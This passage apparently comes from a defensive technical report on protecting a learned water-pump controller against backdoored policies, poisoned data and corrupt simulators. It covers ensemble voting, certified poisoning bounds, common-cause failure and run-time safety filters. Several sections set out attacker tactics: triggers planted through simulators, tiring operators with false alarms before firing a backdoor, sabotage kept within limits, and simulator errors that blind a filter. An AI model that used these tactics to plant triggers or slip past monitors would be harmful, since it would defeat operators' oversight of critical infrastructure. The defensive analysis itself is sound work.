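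Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, running 23 models in total, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the coding system or the language often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

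Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* and found that the choice of model had the largest effect on whether programs failed independently. When five programs voted on each answer, programs from a single model achieved 24% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and those from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Rewording the request had almost no effect. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where an attacker would also want to place a trigger.

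These mistakes were accidental, and they are becoming rarer. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and newer models write better code. Wheeler's dissertation discusses Knight and Leveson's result and argues that two programs may well share an accidental error but are extremely unlikely to acquire the same elaborate malicious feature by accident. Correlated mistakes therefore don't undermine independent retraining as a defence against a dishonest vendor.

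Errors shared by both reward programs matter if the attacker controls the coding assistant or knows a mistake that it habitually makes. For example, an assistant might reset the stale-water flag at the wrong hour whenever the clocks change. Both reward programs would then contain the error, and both policies would learn from it. The parties should use assistants from different developers, and a person should read the reward code, which is probably less than a page for the pump schedule. Ron and colleagues traced several failures to an ambiguity in the specification, so the utility also has to state its aims precisely before either party starts.

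### The vendor's trade secrets

A vendor may refuse to cooperate because it sells its simulator, reward design and training settings, and the second party could be a competitor. This concern is reasonable but applies mainly to the weaker forms of retraining, such as changing only the seed, which requires the vendor's entire training setup. A second party that builds its own simulator and code instead needs the utility's drawings, records and aims, none of which belong to the vendor. Comparing the policies requires the vendor's weights, which are already on the utility's server, although the licence may forbid the utility to analyse them or show them to others.

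Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the mystery-shopping method cannot test a service that trains on its own private data, because the authority could not train comparable reference models without that data.

Where the second party does need the vendor's material, a neutral body can do the work. Wheeler proposed that, for commercial compilers, an organisation that many users trust would examine the source code in confidence and publish only the hashes of the files it had checked. A test laboratory could likewise retrain the pump policy under a confidentiality agreement, or recalculate a sample of training steps with a second engine, and give the utility only the result. Wheeler's dissertation suggests that customers treat a supplier that refuses to show its material even to a neutral third party as a higher risk than suppliers that agree.

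The vendor may still have a commercial objection after the secrets are safe. If the utility can get a good policy from the second party and intends to run it, the vendor will ask why the utility is still paying for the vendor's work. The utility could pay each party for delivering a policy that passes the tests, regardless of which policy it installs.

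## Cross-checking policies that were trained separately

A utility with several separately trained policies can run them all together as an ensemble. Every minute, each policy receives the same measurements and proposes an action, and a small program called the voter compares the proposals before any command reaches the pumps. If only one policy contains a backdoor, the others still propose sensible actions when the trigger appears, so the utility has some protection even if nobody finds the backdoor. It loses that protection if the same corruption reached most of the policies.

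### Voting, middle values and alarms

If policies choose from a short list of actions, two of them agree in a state s when π₁(s) = π₂(s). If they set a quantity, such as the opening of a valve, exact equality is too strict. They then agree when

|π₁(s) − π₂(s)| ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance that the plant's engineers choose.

Voting works well when the policies choose from a short list of actions. The plant carries out the action that most policies chose. This requires at least three policies, so that two good ones can outvote a bad one.

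For numerical outputs, the voter can take the median. Suppose two untampered policies output valve openings of 40% and 44% for a cooling valve, and a corrupt one outputs 100%. Averaging would open the valve to about 61%, while the median is 44%. If the corrupt policy outputs 0% instead, the median is 40%. One corrupt policy out of three can never push the median outside the range between the two untampered outputs, but two corrupt policies can set it to any value.

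Two policies are enough to raise an alarm when they disagree. The alarm does not show which policy is wrong, so the plant needs another means of control while the operators find out.

### Two good policies with a bad average

Combining the policies' actions can do harm even when no policy has been tampered with. Suppose the water utility replaces two of its fixed-speed pumps with variable-speed ones. The tank stands 40 metres above the pumps, and each pump can push water up 60 metres at full speed. One policy fills the tank by running pump 1 at full speed with pump 2 off, and the other fills it by doing the reverse.

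The average runs both pumps at half speed. The height to which such a pump can lift water falls with the square of its speed, so each now manages

60 × 0.5² = 15 metres.

No water reaches the tank, and both pumps use electricity for nothing.

Taking the middle value for each pump separately can be just as bad. If three policies each run a different pump at full speed, the three proposals for pump 1 are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the middle one is 0%. The same happens for the other two pumps, so the voter switches off all three, even though each policy proposed running one to fill the tank.

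The voter should therefore carry out one policy's whole action and never combine parts of several. It can still take the middle value of a quantity common to all the proposals, such as the expected flow into the tank, and then carry out the complete action that produces it. With fixed-speed pumps, it could hold one vote on whether to run a pump and another on which pump to run. Three policies that each choose a different pump would then agree unanimously on running one, which is the decision that matters for the tank.

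### Splitting the records among 50 policies

For some ensembles, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves how many tampered records the vote can withstand. The method applies to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on logged data alone. The log consists of trajectories, unbroken sequences of states, actions and rewards. For the pumps, one day could be one trajectory.

1. The trainer hashes each trajectory and uses the result to assign it to one of, say, 50 parts. The assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, so changing one day cannot move any other.
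2. The trainer trains one policy on each part.
3. In operation, all 50 policies vote, and the action with the most votes wins. A fixed order of actions settles ties.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose action a has n_a votes and its closest rival b has n_b. Adding or removing one trajectory changes one part, which changes at most one policy. At worst, that policy switches its vote from a to b, and the gap between them shrinks by two. After K such changes, a still has at least n_a − K votes and b has at most n_b + K. Action a is therefore certain to win if

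n_a − K > n_b + K, which is the same as n_a − n_b > 2K.

If, in a given minute, 35 of the 50 policies vote to run pump 2, 10 vote to run none, and the other five choose other pumps, then pump 2 leads by 25 votes. Twelve additions or removals could at worst narrow the count to 23 to 22, which leaves the decision unchanged. A thirteenth could make it 22 to 23.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes the old trajectory from its part and adds a new one, possibly to a different part. The decision therefore survives only six replacements. Editing a stored day replaces a trajectory, so the limit of six applies to most tampering with a plant's records.

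The utility can apply the same count to the data it has, without seeing the untampered dataset. If the vote on those data is 35 to 10, and those data differ from the clean version by at most 12 additions or removals, then policies trained on the clean version would have chosen the same action. Wu and colleagues also prove that the limit is the best possible for this kind of vote, because in some cases one more change flips the decision.

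The counting assumes that an untouched part always produces the same policy. If training is random, a policy's vote could change without any tampering. The fixed seeds and deterministic settings used for exact replay prevent this.

### Voting over several time steps

In some states the policies are nearly evenly split, so a small amount of tampering can tip the decision. Wu and colleagues call these bottleneck states. In one of their examples, six policies choose between two actions, and at the latest step they split three to three. The tie-breaking rule picks action 1, and a single changed vote would overturn that choice.

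If the voter adds up the votes from the last seven steps, the count is 36 to 6, because the policies had mostly agreed until then. An attacker who takes full control of one policy can move seven votes from one side to the other. With two policies the count becomes 22 to 20 and action 1 still wins, so the decision now survives the takeover of two policies instead of none. A variant that chooses a new window length at each step survives the takeover of one.

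Voting over several steps works when the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, the player mostly walks forward, and this kind of voting gave stronger guarantees with no loss of score. In Breakout, where a paddle has to chase a ball, 50 policies that voted one step at a time scored 60 on average, and voting over four steps cut this to 15. A single policy trained on all the data averaged 98, although its scores varied enormously.

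Pump scheduling is more like Freeway, since the best pump to run rarely changes from one minute to the next. A longer window should also reduce switching, which would make a pump last longer. In a driving simulator, a four-step window cut action changes from 56% of steps to 26%, but it made the driving much worse.

### Limits of the vote

Fifty policies can tolerate at most 25 changes to the training data, even if they vote unanimously, and collecting more data does not raise this limit. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, and the best-protected decision tolerated changes to about 0.02% of them. More policies would tolerate more changes, but each would be trained on less data.

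That trade-off is severe for the utility, whose two years of records contain only 730 days. Each of 50 policies would train on about 15 days, and some would have almost no summer data. The vendor could instead train ten policies on 73 days each, but then even a unanimous vote would withstand only five changes, or two altered days.

Every date occurs exactly once in the utility's log, so the trainer could assign each day to a part by hashing its date instead of its contents. An altered day would then stay in its part and affect only one policy, and the 35-to-10 decision would withstand 12 altered days instead of six. That would be enough for a level sensor that sent false values for a week, but not for a month.

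The vote is also likely to be weakest where a backdoor acts, because honest policies that have never encountered the trigger may vote for different actions. If the split is 20 to 17, the decision is certain to survive only one changed vote. However, the voter has the count as soon as the state occurs, so it could treat the decision as unreliable whenever the vote is close. This check would be sensible and add little overhead.

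Wu and colleagues offer a second guarantee, a lower limit on the policy's total reward. A program calculates this limit by following every course of events that a given amount of tampering could cause and finding the worst. Unlike the guarantee for single decisions, this requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires a short list of actions. The number of possible courses grows so fast that the calculation covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. A day at the pumping station has 1,440 steps, and water consumption is not deterministic.

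### Training with calibrated noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed several of these restrictions by limiting how much any one record can influence training. At each update, they cap the change that a single record or trajectory can cause, then add random noise to hide what remains. The technique comes from differential privacy, where it was developed to keep published statistics from revealing whether a particular person was in the data. It also defends against poisoning because limiting a record's influence limits the effect an attacker can have by tampering with it.

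Let M(D) be the randomly varying policy that results from training on dataset D, and let D′ be a version of D with up to r changes. The noise guarantees that for any set S of possible policies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The numbers ε and δ are small when there is plenty of noise and few changes, and tampering can then barely alter the odds of getting any particular kind of policy. If rewards lie between 0 and b, it follows that

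J(tampered) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − bδ),

where J is the expected total reward. For example, if a clean policy scores 90 out of 100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the tampered one must average at least 0.607 × 89.9, or about 54.5. The result holds for random environments and for continuous actions such as valve positions. Liu and colleagues use a related but tighter formula for their main results.

In Freeway, Liu and colleagues' method guaranteed that the score would fall by less than half with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout the figures were 2.05% and 0.0075%. These percentages can't be compared directly, even though they differ by a factor of several hundred, because the datasets differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70 of them. If COPA's percentage refers to its original 121,892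 trajectories, 0.008% is about 10. A sevenfold improvement would still be a clear advance, and it would fit their finding that, at similar scores, their best-protected Freeway decisions survived about five times as many changes as COPA's.

The noise lowers performance. The table shows average scores in an untampered environment for two training algorithms, DQN and C51, and the average number of trajectories that could be changed without altering an individual decision.

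| Task and algorithm | No noise | Least noise | Most noise | Changes survived, least to most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.0 | 33 to 102 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385 | 367 | 268 | 3 to 17 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389 | 369 | 103 | 4 to 22 |

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure with continuous joint forces, the score fell from 96.5 without noise to between 90.5 and 83.4. Liu and colleagues also attacked this task. When they reversed the rewards in 10% of trajectories, the policy averaged 68.5, well above the guaranteed minimum of 48.8. With 20% reversed, it averaged 61.0 against a guaranteed 23.2. Real attacks may therefore do much less damage than the guarantee allows, though nobody has shown that these were the worst possible attacks.

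For continuous actions, the method guarantees only the average reward in a clean environment, without the trigger. A backdoored valve controller could satisfy that guarantee with a perfect score, which is a serious gap for a plant worried about backdoors. When the controller chooses from a short list of actions, the method also guarantees individual decisions, including those in a triggered state if the vote there is clear enough. The reward guarantee is also hard to interpret, because half the usual score might mean a slightly wasteful pump schedule or a regularly empty tank.

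No method from 2026 seems to give a better guarantee against poisoned training data. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also proves lower limits on reward, but against an attacker who disturbs the policy's inputs after training. Other methods try to reduce the influence of bad records without counting them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to tell a small, vetted set of trajectories from the rest, then gives more weight to those that resemble the vetted ones. *dataRLsec* (Pandian, 2026) combines this weighting with hash verification. The approach would suit a utility that has a few weeks of readings from its own separate gauge, but it does not appear to have a proven limit on the damage.

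### Fifty policies from one corrupt simulator

All these guarantees depend on the number of changed records, and a corrupt simulator can change nearly every one. If the trigger appears in 1% of training steps, as it did in Rathbun and colleagues' main experiments, the chance that a simulated day of 1,440 steps contains no trigger is

0.99¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000005,

or about one in two million. Practically every day in every part would carry the attack, and all 50 policies would learn it.

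Voting then helps the attacker. If 50 policies each followed the attacker in 92.4% of triggered situations, the lowest rate in those experiments, and their misses fell in different situations, about 46 of them would vote for the attacker's action, and the ensemble would almost always carry it out. The 46-to-4 vote would also be certified to survive at least 20 changes to the data. The certificate would be correct, but an engineer could easily take it for a sign of safety.

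An attacker can tamper with a simulator's data files without changing its equations. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) deals with poisoned collision meshes, the geometry files that determine when objects in a robot simulator touch. A pump simulator has similar files for its pipes and pump curves, and every policy trained in it would use the same files.

Even if nobody has tampered with the simulator itself, the guarantee is weaker if the vendor calibrates it on the full two years of records. One altered day can then slightly change the simulator and, through it, all 50 policies. The counting argument no longer holds because it depends on each day affecting only one policy. To restore it, the vendor would have to calibrate a separate simulator on each part of the data, and 15 days may be too few for that.

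Splitting the data also doesn't protect the utility from the vendor, because the vendor trains all 50 policies. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee if an attacker can modify the training algorithm. An ensemble protects against a dishonest trainer or a bad simulator only if most of its policies come from other trainers and from simulators built on other engines.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

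In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Software engineers have argued for decades over whether programs written this way fail independently. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the expense limited the method mainly to safety-critical systems, but cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

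The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which Ron and colleagues later repeated with AI coding systems. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

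Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Working at different universities and having more experience did little to prevent shared mistakes. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

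The result annoyed the leading advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They objected that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had ever tested whether programs failed independently. The UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

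Knight and Leveson have the stronger case. They claimed only that the failures were not independent for this problem. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, reached the same conclusion. The report on that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the analogy with hardware is weak because physical parts wear out separately, whereas software fails through design mistakes. The critics are right that a problem specified in six pages is small, and nobody can say how far the result extends to large systems. That uncertainty is hard to remove. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence for extremely reliable software. At one failure in a billion hours, a single failure would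 take over 100,000 years of testing to appear.

Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%. A utility can expect an ensemble to prevent many accidental failures, but multiplying the policies' individual failure probabilities would overstate the benefit.

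The UCLA group's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed particular algorithms. This made the programs easier to compare but, in Knight and Leveson's view, too similar for comparison to reveal their errors. Similarly, if a utility gives every trainer the same reward code and plant model, the policies will agree more often, but they will also share any fault in that code or model.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

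A common cause is a shared component or assumption that makes several policies fail together. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose three policies each choose a harmful action in one state out of 1,000, and the voter follows the majority. If they fail independently, the chance p_maj that at least two fail in the same state is

p_maj = 3p² − 2p³ = 3 × 0.001² − 2 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about one in 333,000. The vote makes the system over 300 times more reliable than a single policy.

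Now suppose that 10% of each policy's failures come from a cause that affects all three. Reliability engineers write this fraction as β. The shared failures always defeat the vote, and the rest still have to coincide by chance:

p_maj ≈ βp + 3 × ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000024 ≈ 0.0001.

That is about one in 9,800, so the vote is now only about ten times better than one policy. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the tenth of failures that the policies share. Adding a fourth or fifth policy would do almost nothing, because the vote's failure rate can't fall below βp. Money for another policy would be better spent on removing a shared component.

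Ten per cent is a reasonable figure for illustration. Putting Knight and Leveson's average failure rates into the same formula gives a β of about 5.5%, although the formula fits their programs only roughly because the programs varied so much in quality.

This calculation applies only to accidental failures. A backdoor in a shared component makes all three policies fail whenever the trigger appears, however small p was in testing. Against an attacker, the useful measure is how many separate components or organisations they would have to corrupt to control a majority of the votes, which is two for three policies with nothing in common but only one for 50 policies trained in one vendor's simulator.

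The voter is also a shared component. It can be short enough for a person to read in full, and the utility should write or commission it separately from the policies. If the vendor of one policy also supplies the voter, the other policies add no security against that vendor.

### What happens when policies disagree

Existing systems with two programs respond to disagreement in a way that suits the equipment. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a fixed delay, and the crew could continue and land with backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

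A pumping station has no setting that is safe indefinitely, because switching every pump off eventually empties the tank and leaving one on eventually fills it to the top. There is usually time to respond, so the voter could keep the current pump running for a few minutes to see whether the disagreement passes, then switch to a hand-written schedule and call an operator. With three policies, the two that agree could keep control while an engineer examines the third. A substation or a fast chemical reaction might allow only seconds, so the backup would have to take over automatically.

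Clean policies will cause most of the alarms. If two pump policies agreed about half the time, like the clean policies in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, they would disagree for about 700 minutes a day. Policies that both started from the operators' logged decisions would probably agree more often, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Even rounding can produce false alarms. In an earlier experiment on the launch problem, rounding made programs with essentially the same answer appear to disagree, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. A policy that rates two pumps almost equally is just as sensitive to tiny differences.

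The voter can ignore harmless disagreements by comparing the expected consequences of the policies' proposed actions. For example, it might raise an alarm only if the proposals would lead to tank levels more than a metre apart within six hours, and only if this persists for 20 minutes. That delay does little harm when the tank takes hours to drain. The simulator that makes the forecast must not be one used to train the policies, or a backdoor in it could hide the difference.

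If these rules cut false alarms to one in every 1,000 minutes, operators would still get about 526 a year. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 130 hours, which a small utility might find hard to spare. If someone triggered a real backdoor once in ten years, there would be over 5,000 false alarms for every true one. Operators who have dismissed thousands of alarms will probably dismiss the next, and a manager may switch the comparison off.

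An attacker who controls one policy could cause harmless disagreements for months until the staff stop responding to the alarms, and only then use the trigger that empties the tank. A majority vote is safer than an alarm because it blocks the action even if nobody is paying attention. With only two policies, the switch to the backup schedule should be automatic for the same reason, and operators should have to explain why they are switching back. The attacker could still force the plant onto the backup schedule at will, which would waste electricity but keep the water running.

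### Verdict on the six cases

1. **Swapped or edited policy:** The other policies outvote one edited file. This fails if all the files are on the same server, because an intruder who can replace one can usually replace the rest or the voter. Checking signatures is simpler and should come first.
2. **Altered dataset or simulator in storage:** Splitting the data protects clear decisions against changes to a few days, and training with noise can protect against more. Neither stops an intruder with a script who alters the whole file, or one who alters the simulator that every policy uses. Policies trained from separately stored copies do better.
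3. **Trainer who departs from the recipe:** An ensemble from one trainer gives no protection. With three unconnected trainers, a vote blocks a single dishonest one. With two, the utility gets an alarm and has to rely on its backup.
4. **Simulator that is malicious as released:** The vote fails if most of the policies learned in that simulator, and may make the backdoor more reliable. It works if most of them learned in engines that share no code with it.
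5. **Operating data that are false before anyone records them:** The guarantees cover a few falsified days, provided that the utility trains on logged data alone. A sensor that sends false values for months corrupts too many parts of the data, and policies from different trainers inherit the same readings.
6. **Corrupt shared component:** The outcome depends on how many policies contain it. The vote blocks a backdoor in a library that one of three trainers used and carries out a backdoor in a library that two of them used.

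## Whether limits on the running controller make these measures unnecessary

Of the four safeguards, only retraining and voting can stop a backdoor from a malicious simulator, and only with a second engine that shares no code with the first. An engineer at the water utility might reasonably ask why anyone should police the training at all. A run-time limit, which is a check outside the policy that blocks or replaces its actions while the plant is running, could make the policy's history irrelevant. The argument has three premises:

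1. A policy can do serious harm only by taking the plant outside a safe range.
2. Engineers can specify that range.
3. The device that enforces the range does not share the policy's corruption.

If all three are true, the utility should spend its money on limits and leave the vendor's training alone.

The argument is strong because a limit works even if no one finds the trigger. It applies whether the cause is a backdoor, an honest mistake in the reward code or a freak heatwave, so it could cover all six corruption cases. A person can also read a limit, unlike the policy. Control engineers already design systems on this basis. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters as independent of the policy they check. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats every neural network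 as untrustworthy and builds the rest of the system around that assumption.

### From action bounds to separate safety systems

The simplest limit is a fixed bound on each action, such as keeping a valve between 10% and 80% open. Such a bound cannot protect the pump schedule, because all five of the policy's actions are within bounds. The harm comes from choosing the wrong action at a given tank level, so the limit has to take the level into account.

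A safety filter does this by predicting the next state. Let b(h) = h − 3 be the tank's margin above its three-metre reserve. The filter accepts an action only if the predicted next level satisfies

b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(hₜ),

which means that the margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. If the action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the town draws 1,000 cubic metres an hour. With every pump off, the tank falls 1.04 centimetres a minute, so the policy may leave the pumps off until the level reaches about 4.04 metres. After that the filter insists on a pump.

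A check that looks only one step ahead can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. If demand reaches 1,500 cubic metres an hour for three hours and the station can deliver only 1,200, the tank's level falls 56 centimetres whatever the controller does. A tank that starts the peak at 3.5 metres is within its limits but certain to fall below its reserve. Schoellig and colleagues describe two remedies. Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which they are unavoidable. A predictive safety filter checks, before each action, that some backup plan would still bring the plant to a safe state.

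In the Simplex arrangement, a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple trusted one. Nesti and colleagues built it for a motor-driven pendulum that a neural network balanced upright. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the trusted controller could still recover the pendulum from its current position. After a hard push, the network was making the pendulum less stable, so the monitor switched to the trusted controller, which steadied it. The network regained control only once the pendulum was nearly upright, which prevented rapid switching. The network ran in an isolated part of the computer with no direct connection to the sensors or the motor.

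For the pumps, the trusted controller could be the tank-level rules in the network's EPANET file. *Gym4ReaL* uses these rules as a baseline. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related design for pumped-storage power plants, in which the learned part can make only bounded corrections to a commitment that engineers can certify.

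A safety instrumented system is even more separate, with its own sensors, controller and valve or switch. A hazard analysis determines how reliable each of its functions must be. *Perspectives on AI and safety instrumented systems* (Lundteigen, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel whose safety controller closes a shutdown valve. The water utility's equivalent could be a float switch that starts a pump when the water level is low, regardless of SCADA commands.

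*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) discourages frequent chiller switching with a penalty in the reward. This is not a run-time limit, and anyone who tampers with the reward code can remove it. Safety constraints during training don't rule out hidden tampering either, since *PNAct* (2025) planted backdoors in policies trained under them.

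### A learned pump controller on a risk budget

The closest test to the water utility is in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025). Yang, Li and colleagues simulated pumps that fill rooftop tanks on tall buildings, with hourly decisions and real records of water use, electricity prices and carbon intensity. Their risk measure rises when a tank is far from half full or when the pumps draw a lot of power at once.

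The program calculates what a trusted controller would have done under the same demand and adds up the risk it would have taken. The learned policy may act freely as long as its own total risk stays within 1 + λ times the trusted controller's. With λ = 0.4, for example, it may take 40% more risk. If a proposed action would exceed the limit, the program moves it towards the trusted controller's action.

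| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst-case risk score | Worst-case score with unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller alone | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned policy alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned policy, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned policy, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The combined controller never exceeded its budget in the tests. Yang and colleagues prove that it cannot, however bad the learned policy is, so the guarantee should also cover a backdoored policy, although they tested only policies without backdoors. Under the stricter budget, the controller kept only 40% of the learned policy's energy saving, and under the looser one it kept 56%.

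### Damage within the permitted range

The first premise is the weakest. Suppose the trigger makes the pump policy switch a pump on and off every two minutes, so that it starts 720 times a day. The tank level moves by a centimetre or two, and no level limit trips. The limits in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) cover pump flows and tank levels, and would permit this.

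*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) estimates the cost of such wear for a domestic heat pump. It assumes that a €2,000 compressor lasts for about 150,000 starts, so each start costs 1.33 cents. At 720 starts a day, the compressor would last seven months. Even without tampering, one of the paper's two learned policies started the compressor 2.6 to 4.3 times a day, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for the ordinary controller, although the policy's reward penalised every start. That policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm also used in the 2023 water study. A saboteur who only tripled the wear could therefore pass it off as a known weakness of the method.

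Wasted energy is even harder to recognise. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a cautious conventional controller cost $7,640 to run, 24% more than the learned policy. A tampered policy that wasted a fifth of the electricity would cost no more than some untampered controllers.

Defenders of limits can answer that a worn pump or a high bill is not a disaster. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) supports this by describing a trade-off for the attacker, in which hidden attacks do smaller, persistent damage and large, fast damage is hard to hide. The first premise is therefore roughly true for sudden disasters but false for slow losses.

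Water quality is a more serious exception. A policy could hold the tank between seven and nine metres for weeks, well within its limits, while the water goes stale. This is partly a failure of the second premise, because the engineers specified a range of levels but also needed a rule for how often the level must drop. The order and speed of commands matter too. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes attack scenarios in which individually legal commands, sent in the wrong order, cause water hammer, a pressure surge that can damage pipes. Opening or closing a large valve too quickly can also cause water hammer.

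### Rate limits and wear budgets

The utility could add more limits. If every pump must run for at least 30 minutes and then stay off for 30, it can start at most 24 times a day. Ahmed and colleagues note that such timers are normal in the field. A daily cap on starts can be tighter. If the hand-written schedule needs four starts, the utility might allow eight and then switch to that schedule until midnight. It could also cap electricity use at perhaps 10% above what the hand-written schedule would have used. To prevent stale water, it could require the water level to drop below six metres every day or two.

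The backup schedule must still be able to start a pump in the evening, even if the policy has used all eight starts by noon. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with a simple budget, under which the tank could reach a state where every available action broke the rule. Their solution holds back part of the budget, and more of it the further the real tank level is from the level the trusted controller would have produced. Their proof doesn't cover a limit on pump starts, because it requires a smooth measure of risk and a count of starts is not smooth. For the pumps, reserving a few starts for the backup schedule would be a sensible substitute.

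With these replies, much of the first premise holds. A tampered policy can still use its whole budget every day, so in this example it could keep the number of starts doubled indefinitely. The loss is bounded, and an engineer who looks at the monthly count would notice the increase. More seriously, somebody has to think of each kind of harm in advance, and a budget tight enough to make sabotage pointless also removes much of the saving that justified buying the policy.

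### Many sites at once

A vendor may sell the same policy to many utilities, but a limit at one station restricts only that station. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) explains how an attacker could exploit this. The grid's frequency falls if many devices increase their electricity demand together, and rises if they all cut it. Pumps could cause these changes while each stays within its own limits.

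Water pumps alone probably pose little danger to the grid. Lifting 1,000 cubic metres an hour by 40 metres takes about 145 kilowatts at 75% efficiency, so an attacker would need almost 7,000 such stations to move one gigawatt. That is roughly the output of a large power-station unit, and grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of one. The trigger would also have to occur at every station at once. The clock could provide such a trigger, but one that consisted only of a month and a time of day would go off during ordinary testing. The danger is greater if the same corrupt component also reaches controllers for batteries, vehicle chargers or data-centre cooling.

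A local rule can also spread out the change in load by making each station wait a random time of up to 15 minutes before a non-urgent start or stop. The tank level shifts by at most 16 centimetres during the wait. The grid also has its own defences. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) simulated such attacks on a model of the British grid and studied fast-responding batteries as a remedy. The outcome depended partly on where the batteries were relative to the attack.

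### A safe range from the corrupt simulator

The third premise fails if the limit is calculated with the same simulator that trained the policy. Suppose the tampered hydraulic engine overstates the pumps' flow, but only when demand is higher than anything in the utility's records, so calibration doesn't reveal it. The vendor uses this engine to calculate how full the tank must be before an exceptional peak. At a simulated flow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the required level before the three-hour peak is 3.56 metres. If the pumps actually deliver 900, the tank ends at 2.44 metres, more than half a metre below its reserve, without the filter intervening.

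Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed that the same failure can happen without an attacker. They trained safety filters inside a learned simulator of a car, then added a slippery zone where the real car went 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle. One filter relied on disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, but the predictors had all learned the same wrong dynamics and so continued to agree.

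A wider safety margin helps up to a point. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for avoiding collisions between two simulated aircraft as the real speeds moved further from the filter's model. Each filter's collision rate stayed steady until the error was about as large as its built-in margin, then rose. Wider margins also made the safe range less accurate. An attacker who knows the margin can make the simulator's error larger than that.

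Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next measurement and becomes more cautious as the error grows. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best existing filter. The method reacts only after errors occur and has no formal safety guarantee. That is a smaller drawback for a tank that drains over hours than for a robot, and the utility could easily compare predicted and measured levels every minute.

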